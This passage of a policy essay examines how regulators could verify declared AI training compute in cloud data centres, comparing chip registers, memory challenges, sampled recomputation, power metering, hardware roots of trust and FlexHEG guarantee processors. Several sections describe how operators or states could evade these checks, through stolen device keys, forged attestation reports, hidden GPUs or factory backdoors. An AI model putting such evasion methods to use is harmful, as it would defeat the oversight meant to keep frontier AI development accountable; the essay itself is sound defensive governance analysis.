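The rules give operators a strong reason to know their large customers but do little about hidden computation, because a hundred GPUs is far below the threshold and operators supply the information about their own customers.

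### A register with a report at every start

A more direct remedy is to make every chip account for itself. It could work like this:

1. The chip maker enters each GPU in a register when it sells it, together with the buyer.
2. Whenever the GPU starts, it adds one to a permanent counter that nobody can turn back.
3. It signs a report with the counter, its mode and a nonce from the register, and won't run programs until the register has accepted the report.
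4. The register looks for GPUs that have gone silent, and for two machines using the same identity.

The GPUs that the operator restarted over the weekend would have to report an extra start. If someone skipped the report, the counter would show a gap. Today's GPUs won't run ordinary programs in CC mode until the tenant marks the GPUs as ready, so part of the mechanism exists, but the tenant controls it. A compulsory version would need new firmware, and perhaps new hardware for the counter.

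The register would record when each chip started and in which mode, which exposes tenants' schedules, but not what the chip did next. A GPU started to train an undeclared model would send a report as valid as the hospital's. Gloria Z suggests requiring every chip in a data centre to attest that it is running the monitored software. This would expose a second virtual machine running different software, but it would require CPU reports as well as GPU reports. Neither approach covers chips that were never registered, although location checks could help find registered chips that have moved.

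### Testing what memory holds

Gloria Z also suggests random memory challenges, which test whether a GPU is holding the data it is supposed to hold. Suppose an operator declares that a GPU is running a certain model for users:

1. At an unpredictable moment, the overseer sends a random number that determines which parts of memory the GPU has to hash, and in what order.
2. The GPU returns the hash before a short deadline.
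3. A trusted machine with a copy of the model computes the same hash and compares the two.

The test depends on its deadline. A GPU that can read its own memory at 3 terabytes a second needs 27 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes. If it had replaced the declared model with another one, it would have to fetch the original from outside, which would take 1.3 seconds at 60 gigabytes a second.

The regulator receives only a hash and a response time, but somebody has to hold a copy of the model. A separate CVM could hold it, so that the regulator never sees the weights. The method suits inference better than training, because weights change with every training step, which leaves no fixed copy to compare.

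It also tests memory, so the processor cores could be doing something else. If 8 of the 80 gigabytes were free, an operator could use them to train a model of about 500 million parameters, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, and could combine the free space on many GPUs to train a larger one. Requiring the GPU to fill its free memory with random data would prevent that, but would leave an honest tenant no room to work. In CC mode, the tenant would also have to cooperate.

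### Running a sample of the work again

Recomputation can catch exaggerated declarations. In the version that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor checks it as follows:

1. For each job, the operator records hashes of the model, the input and the output, along with the time and the computation used. It combines the records in a Merkle tree, a structure in which one hash at the top commits the operator to every entry below.
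2. The auditor picks packets of traffic at random.
3. The operator proves that each packet belongs to a job it had already recorded. In a tree with a million entries, the proof takes only about 20 hashes.
4. A separate CVM runs the job again and compares the output and the computation used with the declaration.

Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1% of declarations are false, checking 100 at random finds at least one false declaration 63% of the time, and checking 300 does so 95% of the time. The gateway matters because a sample drawn only from the operator's list would miss any work the operator left off it. But a job on a single server might send very little through the gateway.

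The auditor sees only hashes and a pass or fail result, and the model and data stay encrypted outside the CVMs. But if the auditor picked the hospital's job, a second machine would have to process the patient notes, and the hospital would have to keep the notes and its exact software for as long as an audit was possible. That seems to be the largest loss of privacy from any of these remedies, and exempting small jobs would avoid it.

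One technical obstacle is that GPUs don't always produce the same output twice, because rounding varies slightly with the order of the arithmetic. For training, Baker and colleagues consider rerunning only parts of a job, but they say that detecting code and data designed to pass such a partial check is an open problem. Gloria Z adds that such protocols still need testing with frontier models.

### Adding up the whole building

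The last approach checks the declared jobs against a total that the tenants can't change. A meter records the building's power use, and the regulator estimates how much the declared jobs should have used. Any large difference needs an explanation. The regulator can make a similar comparison using network sensors that measure traffic between servers.

The weak point is the precision of the power estimate. If each GPU and its share of the cooling used one kilowatt, the building would draw 10 megawatts, and 100 GPUs would account for 1% of it. A 5% error in the estimate could hide 500 GPUs, enough to reach 10^24 operations in 23 days at full speed. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably predict how efficiently the chips in a given cluster should run a given workload or how much power they should draw.

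Totals reveal the least about any one tenant, and they work even when the operator is the suspect, as long as someone else controls the meter. They can't reveal computation in a building nobody knows about, but Ansari mentions that infrared imaging can detect undeclared data centres by their heat.

### How the layers fit together

No single remedy closes every gap, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews. They divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks: accounting for all use of known data centres, and checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The middle column below shows how each layer applies to the example of 100 hidden GPUs.

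| Layer | How it might expose the 100 GPUs | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Traffic that matches no declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Power that declared jobs don't explain | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
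| Whistleblower programmes | A technician who cabled the servers reports them | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Employees give inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agents or intercepted messages | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

A full version of any layer should be able to verify compliance alone, with the others as backup. The value of that backup depends on the layers failing independently. If three layers each missed a hidden run half the time for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it one time in eight, but they could all miss it together if they relied on the same compromised key. Only the first layer has to rely on a key inside the GPU, so most of the evidence about coverage could come from sources that don't depend on one.

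Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on the open problems. They found a plausible way to address each problem.

The 1% example also falls outside their scope of thousands of chips used for several months. Two thousand GPUs running for 90 days at full speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so this scope roughly fits the EU's threshold. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations would have to detect much smaller groups of chips, which would require more intrusive checks.

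### Who should have to report

The case for making every tenant report is that unreported use by small customers can add up. If they used 20% of the building and reported nothing, 2,000 GPUs would be unaccounted for, enough to reach 10^25 operations in 58 days at full speed. A developer could also pose as many small customers, and its missing reports would look the same as the hospital's.

The argument against this is that nearly all of those tenants are harmless. To keep the burden small, *Governing Through the Cloud* focuses on the few customers that build frontier systems. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that US law may also limit what the government can demand. Lu thinks that requiring providers to report objective figures, such as processing power and training time, is probably constitutional. Forcing a provider to open data that a customer has protected with encryption and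 confidential computing may be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and forcing it to write decryption tools probably violates the First Amendment's ban on compelled speech. A compulsory checker inside the CVM is a harder case, because it reads everything but releases only a verdict.

Lu also criticises a 2024 draft rule that would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs based on what the models might be capable of. The rule didn't explain how to determine those capabilities, and a provider might have had to look at training data to comply. A threshold based on chip-hours or capacity avoids this problem, but it gives customers a reason to split their work. The regulator therefore has to add up usage across companies with the same owner, as BIS now does by looking at the ultimate parent.

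Gloria Z gives the best argument for voluntary reporting. Governments are unlikely to force AI companies to build auditable systems soon, but customers already pay for private systems that use much of the same technology. Voluntary reports could therefore come sooner than mandatory ones and help find faults in the method. But a developer with something to hide would not volunteer. Ansari makes a similar point about the United Kingdom, where the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and nobody has settled how to verify compliance if the developers withdraw.

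For domestic rules, a threshold seems the best choice, provided it applies to tenants rather than chips. The operator would account for every GPU in the building and for each customer's owner and chip-hours, but only tenants above the threshold would have to prove anything about their work. The hospital would appear as 576 chip-hours under its own name, and inspectors could occasionally check that such customers exist. Under a treaty, exempting small tenants would be much riskier, because the operator might invent the hospital, possibly with help from a state that could issue its papers.

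## What a single shared root puts at risk, and the case for two

Location checks, registers and agreed checkers all depend on a valid signature coming from the chip it names. The fourth premise of the case for sharing is that nobody can forge such a signature, or use the root to see more than they should. That premise would fail if someone extracted the secret key from a chip or misused the certificate authority that vouches for the keys. If tenants and overseers shared a root, one such failure could harm both.

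### What stolen keys would allow

A dishonest operator who obtained the device identity keys of eight GPUs could answer the hospital's check of its rented machine with eight valid reports showing secure boot on and every measurement matching, whatever the real hardware was doing. The hospital's CVM might still be genuine, because the CPU has its own root, but it would encrypt the patient notes for an impostor. A firmware update wouldn't help, because whoever holds a device identity key can certify a new attestation key for any firmware. The operator could deceive one tenant after another until Nvidia learned of the theft and revoked the certificates.

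The same keys would let whoever held them deceive a regulator about where the eight GPUs are and, if chips one day reported their operation counts, about how much work the GPUs did.

A regulator that tracks identifiers has some protection, because each key accounts for only one GPU. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed, hiding a large run takes many more keys than robbing a hospital:

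| Aim | Keys needed |
|---|---|
| Read the data of any tenant that rents eight GPUs | 8 |
| Hide 10^24 operations in a year | 32 |
| Hide 10^25 operations in a year | About 320 |
| Any of these, with control of the certificate authority | None |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly contrasts stealing sensitive data, which may take only one compromised device, with evading a licensing rule, which could require altering thousands or millions.

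Misuse of the certificate authority is worse because it requires no stolen chips. A register of sold GPUs would expose an invented identifier, but a second key certified under a real GPU's identifier would be harder to spot. Gloria Z suggests defences that make fraudulent reports more evident. Nvidia could, for example, record each device certificate in a public log as it makes the chip, so that a late or duplicate entry would stand out. But competitors could also use the log to see how many chips Nvidia makes, which the company might not accept.

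### More attackers, and a harder recall

Once the root also signs statements for a regulator, some of the tenants who now want it to stay secure would gain from breaking it, as would smugglers and states trying to evade a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing components such as TEEs were designed for other threat models. If governance relied on them, they would become much bigger targets, and a successful attack could do more harm.

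These attackers could use each other's work. A state that learned to extract keys to hide a training run could use the same method to read hospital records, and a gang that stole keys to get at data could sell them to smugglers.

Sharing a root also makes a flaw harder to deal with. Suppose researchers found one that affected a whole generation of GPUs. The regulator would want Nvidia to revoke the certificates at once, but the key servers of the hospital and every other customer would then refuse those GPUs. Nvidia and its customers would have good commercial reasons to ask for a delay. If the regulator had its own root, it could stop accepting governance reports from those GPUs without interrupting anybody's work.

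One advantage of a shared root is that millions of paying customers rely on it, so it gets more scrutiny than a root built for inspectors alone. Gloria Z expects commercial demand to pay for much of the work of finding and fixing weaknesses. But Gloria Z also notes that a company gains little from making its product withstand extreme adversaries, which are the ones that matter for a treaty.

### Three days with a chip, or several years

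According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's design assumes an attacker who can control the host, watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, write different firmware to the board, and remove the GPU from the server. The design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. They consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

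That reasoning is sound enough for a hospital that rents eight GPUs for three days, but it is much weaker when the attacker owns the chips. An owner with 10,000 GPUs could ruin 50 of them learning how to open one, and would have several years to try. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the H100's existing features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

The security blog Unmitigated Risk recounts how researchers with physical access undermined attestation on current server platforms in 2025. ANSSI found that hardware makers generally don't promise protection against such attackers. A cloud operator can reassure customers by pointing to its guards and locked cages, but an inspector checking the operator itself can't rely on guards the operator employs.

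The number of people an attacker can employ matters too. *Technical Options* predicts that a company evading domestic rules would involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although Volkswagen's emissions cheating involved dozens. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and might have influenced the hardware's design beforehand. A state openly breaking the treaty could use thousands of experts and apply whatever they found to all its chips.

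### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect resistance

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. Against companies and well-funded criminals, it has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it has to leave evidence that somebody can find later, which is roughly the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. A state laboratory can defeat individual chips, but only one at a time, and Ansari considers defeating thousands this way economically implausible.

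How well this works depends on how many chips the operator must tamper with. Suppose tampering always leaves a visible mark, and inspectors examine GPUs at random in a building with 10,000. If the operator has tampered with the 32 GPUs it needs to hide 10^24 operations in a year, the inspectors must examine about 900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has tampered with only eight, to steal from tenants, they must examine about 3,100 for the same chance. By then the patient notes have already been stolen. Evidence of tampering therefore serves overseers better than tenants, which is a problem for a root that is supposed to serve both.

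Another objection is that an operator could report its altered GPUs as lost or broken, so inspectors would need to account for missing chips as well as examine the ones they can find. *Technical Options* also notes that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, though it says that breaking seals across a large fraction of a data centre unnoticed would be hard. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper.

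Perhaps the most serious difficulty, which Ansari raises, is that a state could insert a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, and every chip in a production run would then contain it. Inspectors comparing chips from the same run would find no difference. Tamper evidence does little to establish that chips were sound when they left the factory, though it seems a sensible standard for those that were.

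### The chip maker's position

Nvidia could subvert attestation without stealing a key, because it certifies the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values that verifiers accept, and decides which certificates to revoke. If it signed firmware that leaked tenants' data or misstated an operation count, it could publish matching reference values and every check would pass. A careful customer would see that the measurements had changed. But ordinary updates change them too, and most of the firmware is closed, so the customer couldn't tell what the new version did.

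No public evidence suggests that Nvidia has done this, and the company would risk a very large business if anyone found out. It is harder to judge what the US government might ask Nvidia to do, or might do without asking. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on hardware makers with headquarters in one country. A combined report on CPU and GPU already has two roots, but Intel, AMD and Nvidia all have their headquarters in the United States, so both makers answer to the same government.

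China has raised this concern publicly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

In a post introducing its software for monitoring fleets of GPUs, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Outsiders have no good way to confirm this while the firmware stays closed. The denial is also about hardware, and Nvidia can change what customers have to report while the hardware stays the same. The post described the monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as optional, but Nvidia later decided to require it of neoclouds outside the US.

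A governance root would make the denial harder to repeat. A chip that signs replies to location checks has a tracking function, even if the maker documents it and every government has agreed to it, and a chip that stops without a licence has a kill switch. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would give chip-producing states, mainly the US, so much leverage. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off anyone's reactor. Importing countries would more easily accept a root that only signs reports than one that can also stop the chip.

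### How FlexHEG works

One way to depend less on Nvidia is to put a second processor, with its own root, beside the GPU. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from which the proposal for signed receipts of operations comes. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, chose a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a block buried inside a closed GPU. Later versions call this chip the guarantee processor. It would work like this:

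1. A sealed enclosure surrounds the GPU, its memory and the guarantee processor. A conductive mesh runs through the walls, and its electrical properties change if someone cuts it.
2. If the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secrets, including the key that signs its reports. Some versions also disable the GPU permanently.
3. Data and instructions reach the GPU only through an interlock, a gate that the guarantee processor can read and, in some versions, close.
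4. The guarantee processor records what the GPU does, checks the record against an agreed rule, and signs a short statement such as "fewer than 10^25 operations".
5. Results leave the enclosure encrypted, so that only approved recipients can read them.

The interlock treats the GPU as a black box, so the regulator wouldn't have to trust Nvidia's firmware. Updates could change the rules, but the processor would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties, say three of five governments, had signed it.

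Secure enclosures already exist for small cryptographic devices. *Technical Options* counted four products with the highest US government rating for such devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and found no public reports of any being broken. It still says that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

A GPU is harder to seal than a cryptographic device. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure's walls. GPUs also fail often. Meta's training run for a large model on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If technicians can't open an enclosure without destroying it, the operator needs spare GPUs inside. O'Gara and colleagues add that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If one sensor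 in a thousand misfired each year, a building with 10,000 GPUs would lose ten a year to false alarms.

The 2024 report also describes a weakness in using a separate chip. Someone could intercept GPUs in the supply chain before the guarantee processors were fitted and use them without restriction. Pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the GPU won't run without the guarantee processor, would prevent this, but it would require the GPU maker's help.

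### A processor that reads everything

The information available to the guarantee processor depends on where the interlock is placed. *Technical Options* gives the data rates at three places on an H100 and estimates the computation needed to encrypt the traffic at each, as a share of the chip's computing capacity.

| Place | Data per second | Work to encrypt it | What passes there in the hospital's job |
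|---|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and its memory | 3,000 GB | About 11% | Almost everything, including the notes and the model |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 GB | About 3% | Intermediate training results |
| PCIe, towards the CPU and the network | 128 GB | About 0.5% | The notes and base model going in, the finished model coming out |

*Technical Options* favours the network card, which handles traffic between servers, as a device that others could build without redesigning the GPU. That would suit a training run on thousands of GPUs, but the hospital's eight GPUs are all in one server, so a processor on the network card could monitor little except the start and end of the job. It could get more information by reading the GPU's memory directly, but CC mode blocks other makers' devices from doing that. *Technical Options* suggests that Nvidia may have to change this.

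CC mode also causes a problem on the PCIe connection, where the CVM and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. An interlock between them would receive only ciphertext. Giving the guarantee processor the session keys would let it read the patient notes, but without the keys it can measure only how much data passes and when.

If the extra processor gets the keys, the hospital has to trust one more chip with all its data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 report that an extra processor gives attackers more to attack, and that this one may look particularly worrying because it has extensive access to the accelerator by design. They propose keeping it as simple as possible, publishing its design and firmware, and testing both thoroughly. It would never send anything out without the device owner's permission and review, and could work in a building with no outside connection.

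They also argue that it could improve security, since the enclosure would block many physical attacks that work on today's accelerators. On surveillance, they point out that a determined government could simply sell powerful chips only to licensed cloud companies and order those companies to watch their customers.

The device owner can review what leaves the guarantee processor, but the owner is usually the operator, while the data belongs to the hospital. That review offers little reassurance to a tenant that uses CC mode to keep the cloud company from watching. And if three governments out of five can approve an update, three allied governments can approve one that lets the processor inspect more than the hospital agreed to. The hospital would need to check the guarantee processor's firmware before releasing its decryption key, just as it would check a regulator's program inside the CVM.

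### What a second signature adds

A regulator could also require signatures from two roots on every report, so that a forger would have to break both. *Technical Options* describes a related idea, in which three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and the majority decides.

As an invented example, suppose each root has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, the failures are independent, and 1% of the processors are not working at any time.

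| Valid signatures required | Chance that someone can forge reports | Chance that someone can read tenants' data, if every processor sees it | GPUs out of 10,000 without a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single root | 5% | 5% | 100 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 199 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 14.3% | 3 |

Extra roots make forgery much harder because the attacker has to break at least two, but they make spying easier if all the processors can read the data, since breaking any one of them is enough. The last column matters for coverage because a hidden GPU looks the same as one with a broken processor.

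The gain against forgery would be smaller than it appears in the table, because two processors in the same enclosure are exposed to the same intruder, and two companies may use the same factory. *Technical Options* also warns that using several makers might increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip.

The solution is probably to give the second root access to less information. A meter inside the GPU could sign an operation count, while a processor from another maker signed a measurement of the server's power draw or encrypted traffic volume. The regulator would accept the count only if it roughly matched that measurement. The second signature would be weaker evidence than a full record of the job, because power draw is only a rough indicator of computation. But someone who broke the second root would learn nothing about the patient notes, and someone who forged a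 count would still have to make it consistent with the power or traffic measurement.

### Open designs

The processor that signs these reports could use an open-source design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues recommend building on an existing one, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open security chip. Gloria Z notes that such designs are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. She also argues that components competitors all depend on tend to become public over time, as encryption algorithms and operating systems did.

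An open design lets anyone look for flaws, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Technical Options* suggests scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. It also suggests running some of the logic on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, because their regular structure is easier to inspect and a factory can't easily predict what they will run.

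Making the root open source also doesn't change who certifies its key. If Nvidia built Caliptra into a GPU and certified its key, everyone could read how the root worked, but Nvidia could still certify a false key. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. The main alternative, a physically unclonable function, derives a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its material, but Ansari reports that its security and feasibility for this purpose still need research.

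### The designs compared

| Design | Forgery | Tenant privacy | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root with a separate key for each audience | A stolen device key or a misused authority defeats both uses | Good, if nobody can link the certificates | Low | Perhaps a firmware update, though Nvidia documents no such option |
| FlexHEG, with its own root | The overseer's reports can survive a break in Nvidia's root | Poor if the processor reads all data | High, with enclosures, cooling and spare GPUs | Needs research |
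| An open-source root in the GPU | Flaws are easier to find, but the maker can still certify false keys | Better, since outsiders can check what the root can read | Moderate | Designs exist, but GPUs need a new generation to include them |
| Signatures from two roots | The attacker has to break both | Good if the second root sees only outside measurements | Moderate to high | Partly possible with CPU and GPU; an independent second root needs new hardware |

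Most of this has no firm price. *Technical Options* gives a rough guess of the overhead AI developers would tolerate: 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from the top. If those percentages applied to the price of GPUs, the owner of 10,000 would pay for the equivalent of 100 to 200 more in ordinary circumstances and 2,000 more at the 20% level.

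Separate keys look like the best trade-off for domestic rules, where a cheat would have to do more than forge a report. Under a treaty, extra keys under Nvidia's root will not satisfy a party that distrusts the government of the country where the chips were designed. That party needs a second root certified outside that country.

### How long a second root would take

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024), which Ansari cites, estimates that governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread. If leading chip firms began now, in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

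*Technical Options* reaches a similar range in a different way. It allows one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Devices added to existing servers could be ready in two to four years if they prove easy to fit. Its estimates for the separate pieces of research total 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them, and it suggests a budget of $10 million to $100 million.

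That is little compared with the cost of a large data centre, so the delay is mainly because the work hasn't started. *Technical Options* expressed hope for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. In April 2026, Ansari still counted FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research. Each year of delay adds more GPUs without a second root, and Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last. Governments can demand changes to these chips because few companies make them, and China is spending heavily to change that.

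Even if work on a second root started tomorrow, a treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely on GPUs whose single root Nvidia controls. Inspectors could seal some servers and film the rest, and they would have to compare the chips' signed reports with readings from power meters they had installed themselves.
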